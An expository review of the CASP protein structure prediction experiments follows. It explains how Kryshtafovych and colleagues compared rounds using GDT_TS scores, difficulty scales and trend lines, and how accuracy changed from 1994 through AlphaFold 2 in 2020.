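# The CASP progress papers: how Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured three decades of protein structure prediction

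## The CASP experiment and how the papers compare one round with another

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test of how well computers can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Research groups have taken part every two years since 1994. The organisers publish papers in the journal *Proteins* that compare the accuracy of each round's predictions with that of earlier rounds. Together, these papers form a record going back to the first test. Andriy Kryshtafovych, of the University of California, Davis, is first author of many of them.

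A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a particular shape, which determines much of what the protein does. Biologists can read sequences cheaply from genes, but finding a structure is slower because it takes laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopy. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the eleventh round by Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016), reports that public databases held about 106,000 experimental structures and 55 million sequences in December 2015. In principle the sequence determines the structure. Predicting a structure means computing the positions of its atoms from the sequence, without the laboratory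 work.

### The blind test

CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures are not yet public, because developers can always tune a method until it reproduces structures they already know. Experimental groups, including large centres that solve structures in bulk, provide the proteins, and the organisers give out only the sequences. The Prediction Center, which handles the data for CASP, described the submissions to CASP8 as "true predictions", as opposed to "post-dictions" of structures already known. Each test protein is called a target, and each predicted structure submitted for it is called a model.

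In CASP13, held in 2018, 98 research groups from 21 countries tested 185 methods and submitted over 57,000 predictions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Automated servers had 72 hours for each target. Other groups had three weeks, which allowed heavier computation and human judgement, although human input had become rare by then. Independent assessors then compared the models with the experimental structures without knowing who had made each model. In earlier rounds too, according to the Prediction Center's *9th Community Wide Experiment* page, the assessors worked mainly from numerical scores that the Center supplied and could add their own measures.

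How a group models a target depends mostly on whether it can find a template, an already solved structure similar enough to copy from. In template-based modelling, the group searches for related sequences to find a template, aligns the two sequences, copies the template's backbone and then tries to repair the parts that differ. Mistakes in the alignment cause large errors in the model. Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (2003), in *Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments*, point out that a shift of one residue misplaces the backbone by 3.8 angstroms and a shift of four by about 10 (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). Free modelling is for targets where a sequence search finds no template, so the group has to build the fold some other way. Assessors put doubtful cases in a class between the two. Papers on the rounds before CASP7 use an older division into comparative modelling,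 fold recognition and new folds, also ordered from easy to hard.

The border between the categories shifts over time because it depends on what the search programs of the day can detect and which structures experimenters have already solved. A protein that counted as free modelling in one round might have had an obvious template a decade later. Comparing the average free-modelling scores of two distant rounds would therefore mix up better prediction with a change in which proteins count as free modelling. Much of the procedure below is meant to avoid that problem.

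### The papers in the series

Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (1999) made the first comparison, after three rounds, in *Some Measures of Comparative Performance in the Three CASPs*. Venclovas was also first author on the CASP4 paper, *Comparison of Performance in Successive CASP Experiments* (Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues, 2001), and the CASP5 paper (2003). Kryshtafovych became first author with the CASP6 paper, *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues, 2005). Kryshtafovych and co-workers then compared CASP7 with CASP6. *CASP8 results in context of previous experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult, 2009) and *CASP9 results compared to those of previous casp experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult, 2011) came next, followed by a comparison for CASP10.

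From CASP11 on, each round's overview article includes the comparison across rounds. John Moult of the University of Maryland, the senior figure in the series, is first author of the CASP11 overview, and Kryshtafovych is a co-author. On the CASP13 overview, Kryshtafovych is first author and Moult is last. The people who run the test therefore also measure its progress, which has helped keep the methods steady. Venclovas and colleagues argued in 2001 that the growing number of rounds called for stable, standard ways of comparing them.

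### Choosing the models

Groups submit many models for each target, and CASP11 received almost 60,000 for 100 targets. In 1999 Venclovas and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which models to compare: the model each group was most confident in, the best model from any group, and the average over the best models from up to six groups. The first led to the same conclusions about alignment as the other two, and the CASP5 and CASP6 papers use only the best model and the six-group average.

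The best model on each target represents the front of the field, and the six-best average represents the field as a whole. Venclovas and colleagues decided in 2003 not to average over all entrants, because many are not professional computational biologists or are trying out a new idea without expecting it to win. Their scores would be a poor measure of what the field could do.

Both choices make the field look somewhat better than it is. Kryshtafovych and colleagues pick the best model by comparing the models with the experimental structure, which a biologist who needs a structure doesn't have. Modellers told them in 2005 that for small proteins they often generated accurate models but could not tell them apart from worse ones. The best model also comes from different groups on different targets. On the 25 hardest targets of CASP6, the most consistent group had a model in the top six for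 only 13, though this was far more than expected by chance, as the authors showed by drawing six "winners" at random for each target. A line through the best models therefore shows the best result from any group on each target, and any single method would lie below it unless it won every time.

The best score on a target also tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if nobody improves. In CASP1 some targets had predictions from fewer than six groups, whereas more than 200 groups took part in CASP6, so some of the earliest gains may come from the larger number of groups. This matters less for later comparisons, since CASP11 had 207 groups, about as many as CASP6. The six-best average is less sensitive to one lucky model, but it understates the best result when one group does far better than the rest. If one group scores 90 on a target and the next five score 60, the average is 65.

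### Scoring a model with GDT_TS

To score a model, a program lays it over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue's alpha carbon, a backbone atom, is from its position in that structure. A model can be right in one part and badly wrong in another, and a single overall fit may show neither, so the program starts from many short stretches of three, five or seven consecutive residues. It fits each stretch, adds every other residue that falls within a distance limit, and fits again, repeating this until the group of residues stops changing. It does this for limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms and, for each limit, keeps the fit that includes the most residues.

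GDT_TS is the average of the four results. Writing P1, P2, P4 and P8 for the percentages of residues within each limit:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose 40 percent of the residues lie within 1 angstrom, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8. The sum is 280 and the score is 70. A residue placed within 1 angstrom normally counts at all four limits, while one that is 6 angstroms out counts only at the last, so the score gives partial credit for being roughly right. (The program finds the best fit separately for each limit, so the residues that count at 1 angstrom need not all be among those that count at 2.)

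According to the CASP13 overview, a random model typically scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 usually has the correct overall fold, and one above about 75 has many of the atomic-level details right. The highest score achievable in practice is somewhat below 100, because the experimental structures contain errors and a crystal can hold a protein in a slightly different shape from the one it has in solution. In 2005, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the task would be complete when almost all models scored above 90, however difficult the target. Because random models score 20 to 30, a method can show skill only over a range of some 60 or 70 points, and a rise from 30 to 60 is much more than a doubling of skill.

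GDT_TS works over a wide range because different distance limits distinguish models at different levels of accuracy. Good template-based models have nearly every residue within 8 angstroms, so the 1 and 2 angstrom limits separate them. The wide limits separate rough models of new folds. The score is weaker at both ends of the range. Near the top, a real improvement in a model raises GDT_TS only a little, so the CASP6 assessors introduced a stricter version with limits from 0.25 to 2 angstroms. Near the bottom, experts who look at the models do not always agree with the score. According to *Assessment of CASP7 structure predictions for template free targets* (2007), the models judged best by eye tended to be in the top few percent by GDT_TS but were typically not the highest scorers. In 2005 Kryshtafovych and colleagues conceded that the field still had no adequate measure for models this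 approximate.

The progress papers also did not use GDT_TS to compare rounds until CASP5, when the authors calculated scores for the earlier rounds retrospectively. The 1999 paper relied on alignment accuracy (the share of residues matched to the right place) and, for the hardest targets, on counts of residues within each distance. The Prediction Center's *TS Analysis* page also marks the results of CASP1 to CASP9 as recalculated in 2019 with updated comparison programs, so an old score in the archive may differ slightly from the one in print.

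### Ranking targets by difficulty

No two rounds use the same proteins, so a higher average score could just mean that the targets were easier. To allow for this, Kryshtafovych and colleagues rate each target's difficulty by how similar it is to proteins whose structures were already known.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues begin by comparing the target's experimental structure with every structure that was in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at the time of the test. For CASP5 and CASP6, they used the program LGA to lay one structure over the other, counted how many pairs of alpha carbons came within 5 angstroms, and took the most similar structure as the template. When several structures were about equally similar but one had a clearly closer sequence, they chose that one. For each target, the comparison gives the share of the structure that matches the template and the share of amino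 acids that are identical within the matching part.

Both are needed. Sequence identity is a good guide to difficulty among close relatives but says little about distant ones, for which the amount of shared structure is more informative. The authors rank the targets on each figure and average the ranks:

Difficulty = (rank by structural similarity + rank by sequence identity) / 2

With targets ranked from easiest to hardest, one that ranks 10th on structure and 50th on sequence gets a difficulty of 30. So does one that ranks 30th on both, although the two would present a modeller with rather different problems. The authors accept this loss of detail to get a single difficulty scale. Ranking also discards the distances between targets, so ten places can mean a large change in similarity in one part of the scale and a small one in another.

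For CASP6, Kryshtafovych and colleagues tested 15 alternatives to the scale, some based on ranks and some on absolute values, and judged each by how well it correlated with the quality of the best models. The original scale correlated best, so they kept it. The test was reasonable, but it favours whatever scale suits the methods of the time, and in 2004 those methods depended heavily on templates. Results from a method that did not need templates would be less likely to follow the scale.

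The later papers show no sign of a change in principle. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe their CASP9 methods as similar to those of previous papers, and the CASP13 overview still defines difficulty by a target's relation to known proteins in both sequence and structure. But these descriptions are too general to reveal a new threshold or program, and such details did change early on. The 1999 ranking used a different program, DALI, to superimpose structures. In 2005 the authors thought 3.8 angstroms was a better limit than 5 but kept 5 so that the new figures would be consistent with the old.

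Individual targets can be misplaced on the difficulty scale. Part of the CASP3 target T0083 had a distant relative among the known structures, and the rest was a new fold. The target ranked as quite difficult, yet many groups modelled the related part well. The organisers deal with some such cases by splitting proteins into domains, parts that fold as separate units. In CASP13, the 80 assessed structures became 111 units for scoring. Assessors can see the domains in the experimental structure, but predictors have only the sequence. For template-based targets, the CASP5 and CASP6 papers therefore split a protein only where a predictor could probably have seen the division.

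The scale is least reliable for the hardest targets. A protein with a new fold has no real template, so its "best" one may resemble it only by accident. The 5 angstrom limit makes this more likely, particularly for small proteins. Venclovas and colleagues called the scale "not relevant" for new folds in 2003. They and their successors in 2005 also analysed those targets separately, ordering them by size and counting the residues within each distance limit. The difficulty of predicting a new fold also depends on factors other than size, such as how far apart along the chain the touching residues lie.

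### Smoothing and trend lines

Individual scores vary widely because two targets of equal rank can differ in many ways that the difficulty scale leaves out. From the first paper on, the authors smoothed the scores by averaging each target's score with those of its four nearest neighbours in difficulty from the same round, two on either side. In the CASP6 paper they also fitted a smooth curve to each round's points. Later overviews show these trend lines, one for each CASP, with accuracy on the vertical axis and difficulty on the horizontal. If one round's line is above another's, its best models were more accurate on targets of similar difficulty.

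Smoothing makes an overall shift easier to see but adds no information. Neighbouring points share four of their five targets, so a single exceptional model lifts five points in a row and can look like a broad improvement. CASP5 contributed 62 targets to the comparison and CASP6 71, spread over the whole range of difficulty, so few targets determine the curve at either end. Venclovas and colleagues warned in 1999 that with so few examples and so much noise it was hard to reach statistically significant conclusions. That warning still applies to small gaps between the lines of successive rounds, though large gaps that run across much of the scale are much harder to attribute to noise.

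### Growing databases and changing targets

Experimenters solve more structures every year, and the difficulty scale partly accounts for this. It uses the best template available at the time, so a protein that gains a close template moves to the easy end and its higher score does not count as progress. The trend lines thus show how well groups do with a template of a given closeness. Models of a protein picked at random can improve even when the trend lines do not move. Moult and colleagues measured the difference by running one unchanged server, FFAS03, on the CASP11 targets twice, first with current databases and then with those from the time of CASP8, six years earlier. The newer databases raised the score for a substantial fraction of targets, in some cases by 60 points.

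Sequence databases also grow, and the scale does not account for this. Related sequences help a group detect a distant template and align the target with it correctly. In 2005 Kryshtafovych and colleagues listed the number and spread of related sequences, along with the number of additional templates, among the factors they had left out, and described the effect as noise. That description is fair within one round, but the amount of data mostly increases between rounds, which raises the later trend lines. They said it was unclear how much of the first decade's improvement came from better methods and how much from more data.

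Comparing the best models with those from an unchanged program on the same targets checks the trend lines without relying on the difficulty scale. Moult and colleagues did this for each round from CASP8 to CASP11 using the server SAM-T08, which had not changed since CASP8 but could draw on current databases. If methods had been improving, the best models' lead over the server's should have grown. It did not grow substantially, which agreed with the trend lines, and using FFAS03 as the baseline gave a similar result. This test is probably fairer than the scale because both sides predict the same proteins with access to the same data, but it can cover only rounds for which an old program has been kept running.

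The kinds of protein in the test have changed as well. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2014) report more irregular structures and more proteins made of several domains or several chains in the CASP10 overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*. The share of targets from the large structure-solving centres fell from 80 percent in CASP10 to 60 percent in CASP11, and CASP13 brought in large complexes solved by electron microscopy. The scale would rank two proteins alike if they were equally far from their nearest templates, even if one was much more irregular. For CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked that the free-modelling targets of the last three rounds differed very little in average difficulty, and that those of CASP12 and CASP13 were almost equally similar to known structures. A large difference between those two rounds is therefore unlikely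 to be because the targets in one happened to be easier. The check does not cover how many related sequences were available for each target, so they also plotted accuracy against that number.

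## Accuracy from 1994 to 2016: early gains, a long plateau and a renewed rise

### The first decade

The largest early gain came between the first two rounds. In 2003 Venclovas and colleagues plotted the best models from all five rounds up to then, and those of CASP2 (1996) scored clearly higher than those of CASP1 (1994) over most of the difficulty range. The results of CASP2, CASP3 (1998) and CASP4 (2000) were hard to tell apart. Alignment accuracy showed much the same pattern. In 2001 Venclovas and colleagues had found a clear improvement from CASP1 to CASP2, none from CASP2 to CASP3, and one at CASP4 that they called "barely detectable".

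Free modelling improved more steadily, from a very low start. Venclovas and colleagues counted the new-fold targets for which at least one model had 40 residues within 4 angstroms of their true positions. There were none in CASP1, one in CASP2, five in CASP3 and ten (out of 16) in CASP4. These counts probably overstate the gain, because the number of targets and the mix of folds changed. Among the seven shortest targets, the count was three in both CASP3 and CASP4. One group accounted for much of the success in CASP4, with a model among the six best on 15 of the 16 targets. All six targets on which every group fell short consisted mainly of beta strands, which methods of the time handled badly.

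In CASP5 (2002) the gain was modest and came on targets of medium difficulty, where new "meta-servers" combined the output of several prediction servers into a consensus model. Venclovas and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the best models of the easiest targets, and they thought progress on new folds might have paused. The average of the six best new-fold models rose, but 80 groups submitted models for every new-fold target in CASP5, against 18 in CASP4. The extra attempts could have raised that average even if no method had improved. Venclovas and colleagues found no strong evidence that more groups were doing consistently well.

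For CASP6 (2004), Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported "significant although modest" progress on targets with distant templates. Predictions of new folds also improved modestly, and groups found the correct overall arrangement for several proteins that mix helices and strands. Progress on targets with close templates remained hard to detect, although automated servers got better at predicting them.

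### The two bottlenecks

A group that worked from a template could lose accuracy in two ways. Part of the target might have no counterpart in the template, and the methods of the time could not model that part. In the rest, alignment errors put residues in the wrong place. Both losses are larger for harder targets, and they compound. If 70 percent of a target's residues have a counterpart in the template and the group aligns 60 percent of those correctly, only 42 percent of the protein ends up in the right place.

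Venclovas and colleagues took the best model of each target and divided its number of correctly aligned residues by the maximum possible from copying the best template perfectly. When target and template had more than 30 percent sequence identity, most models reached the maximum and none fell much below 90 percent of it. Between 15 and 30 percent identity, most models were below 90 percent of the maximum and some were as low as 60 percent. Except at very low identity, the CASP5 results were within the range of those from CASP2, CASP3 and CASP4, which suggests that alignment had not improved significantly since 1996.

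No model clearly exceeded the maximum either. Groups were already combining several templates, rebuilding loops and refining their models, but none of this produced a measurable gain over copying one template well. The authors acknowledged that alignment errors might be hiding small improvements, but thought that substantial ones would have been visible. They reported that both bottlenecks had persisted since CASP2.

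They also asked whether the progress so far had come from larger databases or better methods, and answered "a bit of both". Database growth had mattered most for new folds, where the successful methods drew on known sequences and structures and had overtaken older ones based on physics. But using the data had taken a great deal of work on algorithms. Results from the next decade support the view that better methods mattered, since the databases kept growing while the best models at a given difficulty hardly improved.

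### Improvements beneath a flat curve, 2006 to 2014

In *Evaluation of the template-based modeling in CASP12* (2018), Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues described the overall accuracy of template-based models as largely unchanged from CASP5 to CASP12 (2016). This period includes CASP7 (2006), where the most visible success was in free modelling. On their website, the CASP organisers illustrate progress on small proteins with a CASP7 model that scored 75 on GDT_TS. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no noticeable advance in CASP8 (2008) by the basic measures at any level of difficulty. After CASP9 (2010), the organisers again called progress modest, with signs of better accuracy for some classes of target.

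In *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments* (2014), Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult compared the 2012 results with those of CASP5, a decade earlier. Overall backbone accuracy had changed little, which they called puzzling because they saw real improvement in other respects.

Groups had become much better at modelling regions that the best template does not cover. As early as CASP8, more of the best models exceeded the alignment accuracy possible from a single template than in any earlier round. These gains hardly raised GDT_TS, which counts every residue, because groups still made mistakes in the regions that the template did cover. Kryshtafovych and colleagues later compared the gains and losses for targets with at least 15 residues missing from the template. In CASP11 (2014), the best models placed about 30 percent of the missing residues correctly, but on average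 they lost slightly more residues by misplacing parts present in the template than they gained elsewhere.

Groups also got better at choosing among their own candidate models. They may submit up to five models per target and must mark the one they think is most likely to be accurate. By CASP8, they lost less accuracy than before when they chose the wrong one. This directly helps biologists who need a single structure. The trend lines show little of this improvement because they follow the best submitted model, whether or not the group marked it.

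In free modelling, the gains were in short proteins and came mostly from fragment assembly, which builds a chain from short pieces of known structures. The method rarely worked for proteins longer than about 100 residues. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) report in the CASP12 overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP) – Round XII*, that in CASP10 no free-modelling target of that length had a model scoring above 50, roughly the level of a correct fold.

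Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult gave two reasons for the flat curve. More structures in the database had made it harder in some ways to pick the best template, and experimenters were solving larger and more unusual proteins, so a target of a given rank was harder than before. Both reasons are plausible, but they can't explain the whole plateau, because the best models also barely increased their lead over SAM-T08, an unchanged server that predicted the same proteins using the same databases.

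### Direct and indirect contacts

Predicting contacts, the pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein, ended the plateau in free modelling. CASP counts two residues as in contact if their beta carbons (the first atoms of their side chains) are less than 8 angstroms apart. The most useful contacts are long-range ones, between residues at least 24 places apart in the sequence, because they show how the chain folds back on itself. Assessors usually take each group's most confident long-range predictions, one for every five residues in the protein, and calculate their precision, the share that are real contacts.

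The idea behind the predictions dates from about the time of CASP1. Related proteins share a fold but differ in sequence, and where two residues touch, the choice of amino acid at one position limits the choice at the other. A positive charge fits beside a negative one but not beside another positive one, and two large side chains may clash where a large and a small one fit. If a researcher lines up many related sequences, one per row, then pairs of columns that vary together may be in contact. Older methods scored each pair of columns separately, for instance by their mutual information:

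MI(i, j) = Σ f_ij(a, b) log [ f_ij(a, b) / ( f_i(a) f_j(b) ) ]

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid a in column i, f_ij(a, b) is the share with a in column i and b in column j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. The result is zero if the two columns vary independently.

CASP began assessing contact predictions in 1996, and until CASP11 more than 80 percent of the predicted contacts were typically wrong. In the CASP11 overview, Moult and colleagues traced much of the failure to a basic statistical error. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A varies with B and B with C, so A also varies with C even if the two are far apart. Suppose each position has only two possible states, and the correlation is 0.8 both between A and B and between B and C. A and C will then have a correlation of 0.64 without touching, and a method that looks at one pair at a time will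 rank them above a pair that does touch but has a correlation of 0.5.

The remedy is to model all the positions at once. Statistical physicists already had models of this kind for systems of interacting particles, and several groups adapted them to proteins. A common version gives each possible sequence a probability:

P(a_1, ..., a_L) ∝ exp[ Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ J_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

The h terms describe the bias towards particular amino acids at each position, and the J terms describe the direct coupling between each pair of positions. If A is strongly coupled to B, and B to C, those couplings explain the correlation between A and C, so the coupling between A and C can stay near zero. The program then ranks pairs by coupling strength.

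For a protein of 100 residues, the method has to estimate nearly two million couplings, because there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 400 combinations of amino acids for each pair. It therefore needs a deep alignment, one with many diverse related sequences. That probably explains why the newest of these methods were absent from CASP10. According to *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10*, none of the 114 targets had an alignment deep enough for them.

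### Contact precision doubles

Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*, report that the best group's average precision on free-modelling targets was 21 percent in CASP10, 27 percent in CASP11 (2014) and 47 percent in CASP12 (2016). MetaPSICOV, from David Jones's group at University College London, achieved the 2014 result by using a neural network to combine three of the new coupling methods. No other group that year did significantly better than the best of CASP10. In 2016, 26 groups beat MetaPSICOV's 2014 figure on a set of targets that the assessors considered very similar. The updated MetaPSICOV averaged 43 percent, although Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, cautioned that the assessment may have overstated its performance.

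All this happened before DeepMind, the Google-owned company behind AlphaFold, first took part in 2018. The statistical correction was only part of the cause. Schaarschmidt and colleagues attributed the doubling to better coupling methods together with machine learning and the growth of sequence databases, and by 2016 most entrants fed couplings into some form of machine learning.

Better contact predictions led to better structures, at first in isolated cases. In CASP11 a group modelled T0806, a new fold of 256 residues, with a root-mean-square error of 3.6 angstroms, far more accurate than any model from earlier rounds for a protein of that size. Four free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues had a model that scored above 50 that year, compared with none in CASP10, though CASP11 also had about three times as many free-modelling targets. In CASP12, half of the 32 targets longer than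 100 residues passed the same mark, which is much harder to explain by the number of targets.

Moult and colleagues found that the best models in CASP12 were about twice as accurate on targets with good contact predictions as on those with poor ones. That difference alone could mean that some proteins are easier in every respect. Schaarschmidt and colleagues tested the link more directly by running the modelling program Rosetta on 14 targets with and without the predicted contacts. Adding the contacts raised GDT_TS by up to 26 percent among the top five models, which supports a causal effect.

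### Template-based modelling moves again

CASP12 also ended the plateau in template-based modelling, which the organisers had not expected. Recent rounds had shown so little progress that they appointed no independent assessor for the category and analysed the results themselves with the Prediction Center's staff. Kryshtafovych and colleagues headed their findings "Any progress? Yes, finally". The best models scored about 10 GDT_TS points higher than in CASP11 on targets of medium difficulty and over 15 points higher on the hardest template-based ones. One exceptional model, for target T0868, raised the trend line for the hardest targets, but the line stayed above that of CASP11 even without it. The median models also gained about 10 points across the whole range of difficulty, so the improvement extended beyond a few leading groups. According to the CASP organisers' website, backbone accuracy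 improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the previous ten years.

Easier targets are unlikely to explain the rise. On average, targets in both rounds shared 17 percent of their sequence with the best template, which covered slightly less of the structure in CASP12 (72 percent, down from 76). For the first time, the best model of every template-based target was better than a copy of the best template. Models also began to gain more residues outside the template than they lost within it.

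Contact prediction seems to have contributed little here. Template-based models were no more accurate for proteins with deep alignments, and one leading server did equally well with and without contacts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credited three advances that had been developing during the plateau: better ways of combining templates and building the missing parts, stronger refinement, and better estimates of which models to trust. The model of T0868 shows how such advances could be combined. The best template could supply at most 63 percent of the protein's residues. A server from David Baker's group built the missing pieces and reached a score of 76.5, and another group refined that model to 86.6, with 90 percent of the residues correctly aligned.

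### Where the curve was flat

The plateau in template-based modelling was in the GDT_TS of the best models, compared at equal target difficulty, from CASP5 in 2002 to CASP11 in 2014. GDT_TS did rise over those 12 years, but Moult and colleagues reported "only modest improvement". Alignment accuracy rose noticeably in the same period. On targets of medium difficulty, the best models had about 50 percent of all residues correctly aligned in CASP5, about 60 percent in CASP11 and 70 percent in CASP12.

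In free modelling, the plateau applies to proteins of more than about 100 residues. Moult and colleagues described the category as "largely stuck for the last decade" before CASP11, but said that by then it often worked for small proteins.

A curve that compares targets of equal difficulty also omits what users gained from new templates. Among targets that shared less than 20 percent of their sequence with any known structure, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that 15 percent had a model scoring above 50 in the first four rounds, compared with 56 percent in CASP10 to CASP12. Some of that rise came before the plateau and some came in 2016, but part of it reflects the growing supply of known structures.

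## How the papers measured AlphaFold's jumps in 2018 and 2020

### CASP13: the line stays up

Up to CASP12, the trend line for the best models fell steeply as targets got harder. In CASP13 (2018) it stayed above 60 GDT_TS even for the hardest targets, a level at which a model usually has the correct fold. According to CASP's website, the best models of free-modelling targets averaged 65.7, up from 52.9 in CASP12. The score rose by 24 percent, but accuracy above chance rose by nearly half, because a random model scores about 25.

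DeepMind had the most accurate models overall, but other groups improved too. In the CASP13 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the average of the six best groups on each target, which shows a similar though smaller rise. Template-based models also improved, except on the easiest targets.

Most of the gain came from deep neural networks, which several groups used to predict contacts. These networks treat a protein's contacts as an image in which each pixel represents a pair of residues and is 1 if they touch and 0 if they don't. Developers train the network on proteins of known structure, with alignments of related sequences among the inputs, until it can produce an approximate image for a new protein. The best group's precision on free-modelling targets reached 70 percent, up from 47 percent in CASP12, and several others came close. On 10 of the 31 free-modelling targets, the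 best set of predictions contained no wrong contacts.

The networks could also predict distances, which the older statistical methods could not. A contact map makes no distinction between residues 12 angstroms apart and residues 50 apart, since neither pair touches. A network can instead estimate the probability P_ij(d) that residues i and j are a distance d apart. A modelling program then converts the probabilities into an energy, in essence:

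E_ij(d) = −log [ P_ij(d) / P_ref(d) ]

Here P_ref is the distribution of distances for residue pairs in general, so the energy is low at distances that are unusually probable for this pair. The program adjusts the chain to minimize the total energy over all pairs. Even a small protein has thousands of pairs, and rough distance estimates for that many pairs narrow down the fold considerably. DeepMind used this technique very successfully, but its 2018 methods built directly on ideas from the CASP community, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues later wrote.

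### Were the 2018 targets easier?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the free-modelling targets of CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13 on the difficulty scale and found that their average difficulty differed very little. They also measured how closely the CASP12 and CASP13 targets resembled any known structure, whether or not a sequence search could have found it. The averages were nearly identical and the distributions were close, so a few unusually easy proteins are unlikely to have produced the jump.

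Larger sequence databases do not explain the CASP13 improvement either. In the plot of accuracy against alignment depth (the number of related sequences that differ enough from one another, divided by the protein's length), the CASP13 line lay above the CASP12 line at every depth, so groups were building better models from the same amount of sequence data. New sequences from metagenomics, the bulk sequencing of DNA from environmental samples, had only a modest effect overall, though they greatly enlarged the alignments of two free-modelling targets. With only 31 free-modelling targets, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but these comparisons make better methods by far the most likely cause.

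The number of related sequences still affected accuracy. Every free-modelling target with at least as many effective sequences as residues had a model that scored above 50, while some targets with fewer did not. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem of predicting a single protein's overall fold was "essentially solved", provided a few dozen related sequences were available. They added that models were still much less accurate than X-ray structures.

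### CASP14: AlphaFold 2

In 2020 the trend line fell from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report in the CASP14 overview that about two thirds of the 96 targets had a model scoring above 90, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of roughly 1.5 angstroms. About 30 percent of the free-modelling targets had a model above 90, and 75 percent had one at 80 or above.

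Nearly all of these models came from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's new system. Another group scored higher on only four targets. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median score of 92.4 for the system. They count 58 of 92 domains (63 percent) with scores above 90, using the best of the five models submitted for each.

The assessors ranked groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result lies above the average of all groups. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 and the next group 90.8. These totals compare groups within one round, so they don't directly measure progress since 2018. But easier targets can't explain AlphaFold 2's lead, because all the groups worked on the same proteins.

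In 2020 the best-model line came almost entirely from a single method, AlphaFold 2, rather than from many groups. Choosing the best of its five models with hindsight probably added little accuracy on most proteins, since the models it ranked first averaged 88.0 and all five averaged 87.3.

AlphaFold 2's network produces three-dimensional coordinates itself, whereas the 2018 network produced distance probabilities that a separate procedure used to fold the chain. DeepMind also replaced convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, with attention, which can relate residues that are far apart in the sequence. Contact precision, which had tracked progress up to 2018, did not rise from CASP13 to CASP14, so it would not have shown the 2020 jump. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that groups had put their effort into predicting distances instead of contacts.

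### Why the ceiling is near 90

Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a model that scores above 90 competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy. Because experimental structures contain errors, they expect the practical limit to be below 100. They put it near 90 because the trend lines from earlier rounds reach about that level on the easiest targets.

This estimate is rough because the earlier scores may partly reflect the limits of copying a template, and the CASP14 line starts five points higher. A score of 90 is better understood as the point above which differences between model and experiment become hard to interpret.

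Several low scores in CASP14 seem to come from the experimental structures. Two of the three targets solved by nuclear magnetic resonance had very low scores. One of those proteins moves between different shapes, and the best models may match one of them. For the other, the best models fit the laboratory's distance measurements better than the experimental structure did. A third low score was for a bacterial flagellum subunit whose shape depends heavily on its neighbours in a complex of 52 subunits. Predictors had no specific information about that arrangement.

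Packing into a crystal can also distort a protein. Daniel Rigden, who assessed attempts to refine existing models, looked at seven targets whose best models differed from the experimental structures in small regions. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 were close to a contact with another molecule in the crystal, which suggests that packing had determined their positions. The models may be closer to the proteins' natural shapes in those places than the crystal structures are.

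It is harder to tell how much of the general decline from 95 to 85 comes from poor data. Average scores fell as the resolution of the X-ray structures got worse, and the fall was largest for structures from electron microscopy. But 90 percent of the easiest targets had high-resolution X-ray structures, whereas most of the hardest had low-resolution X-ray data or came from another technique. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore could not separate the effect of poor data from a real benefit of having templates. In the next round, they found no decline with resolution, which weakens the argument that poor data was a major cause in 2020.

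Separate evidence of the models' accuracy comes from experimenters who used them in their own work. X-ray diffraction does not record all the information needed to calculate a structure, but crystallographers can get the rest from a sufficiently accurate model. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP14 models helped to solve three difficult crystal structures in this way, as well as a fourth structure from an electron microscopy map. Another model helped experimenters correct an error in their structure. Models from earlier rounds had helped only occasionally.

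### The results without AlphaFold 2

Kryshtafovych and colleagues also drew a CASP14 line without AlphaFold 2. It is substantially higher than the CASP13 line, which shows that other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold within two years. They did so even though DeepMind published the full details of its 2018 method only many months after the conference and did not release the code. AlphaFold 2's models were still generally much more accurate than those of other groups, and were the only ones to approach experimental quality consistently.

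Automatic servers performed about as well in CASP14 as the best groups overall had in CASP13. The server results don't include AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind entered it in the category that allowed three weeks and human intervention. Some of the servers were open to the public, so biologists could already get predictions about as good as the best from 2018 without waiting for DeepMind to release anything.

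### What "solved" covered

The CASP14 overview says that the problem of computing atomic-accuracy structures from sequence is solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". This claim goes much further than the conclusion after CASP13, which was about the overall fold. It still doesn't cover how proteins fit together in complexes, proteins with no fixed shape, or most questions about how proteins move.

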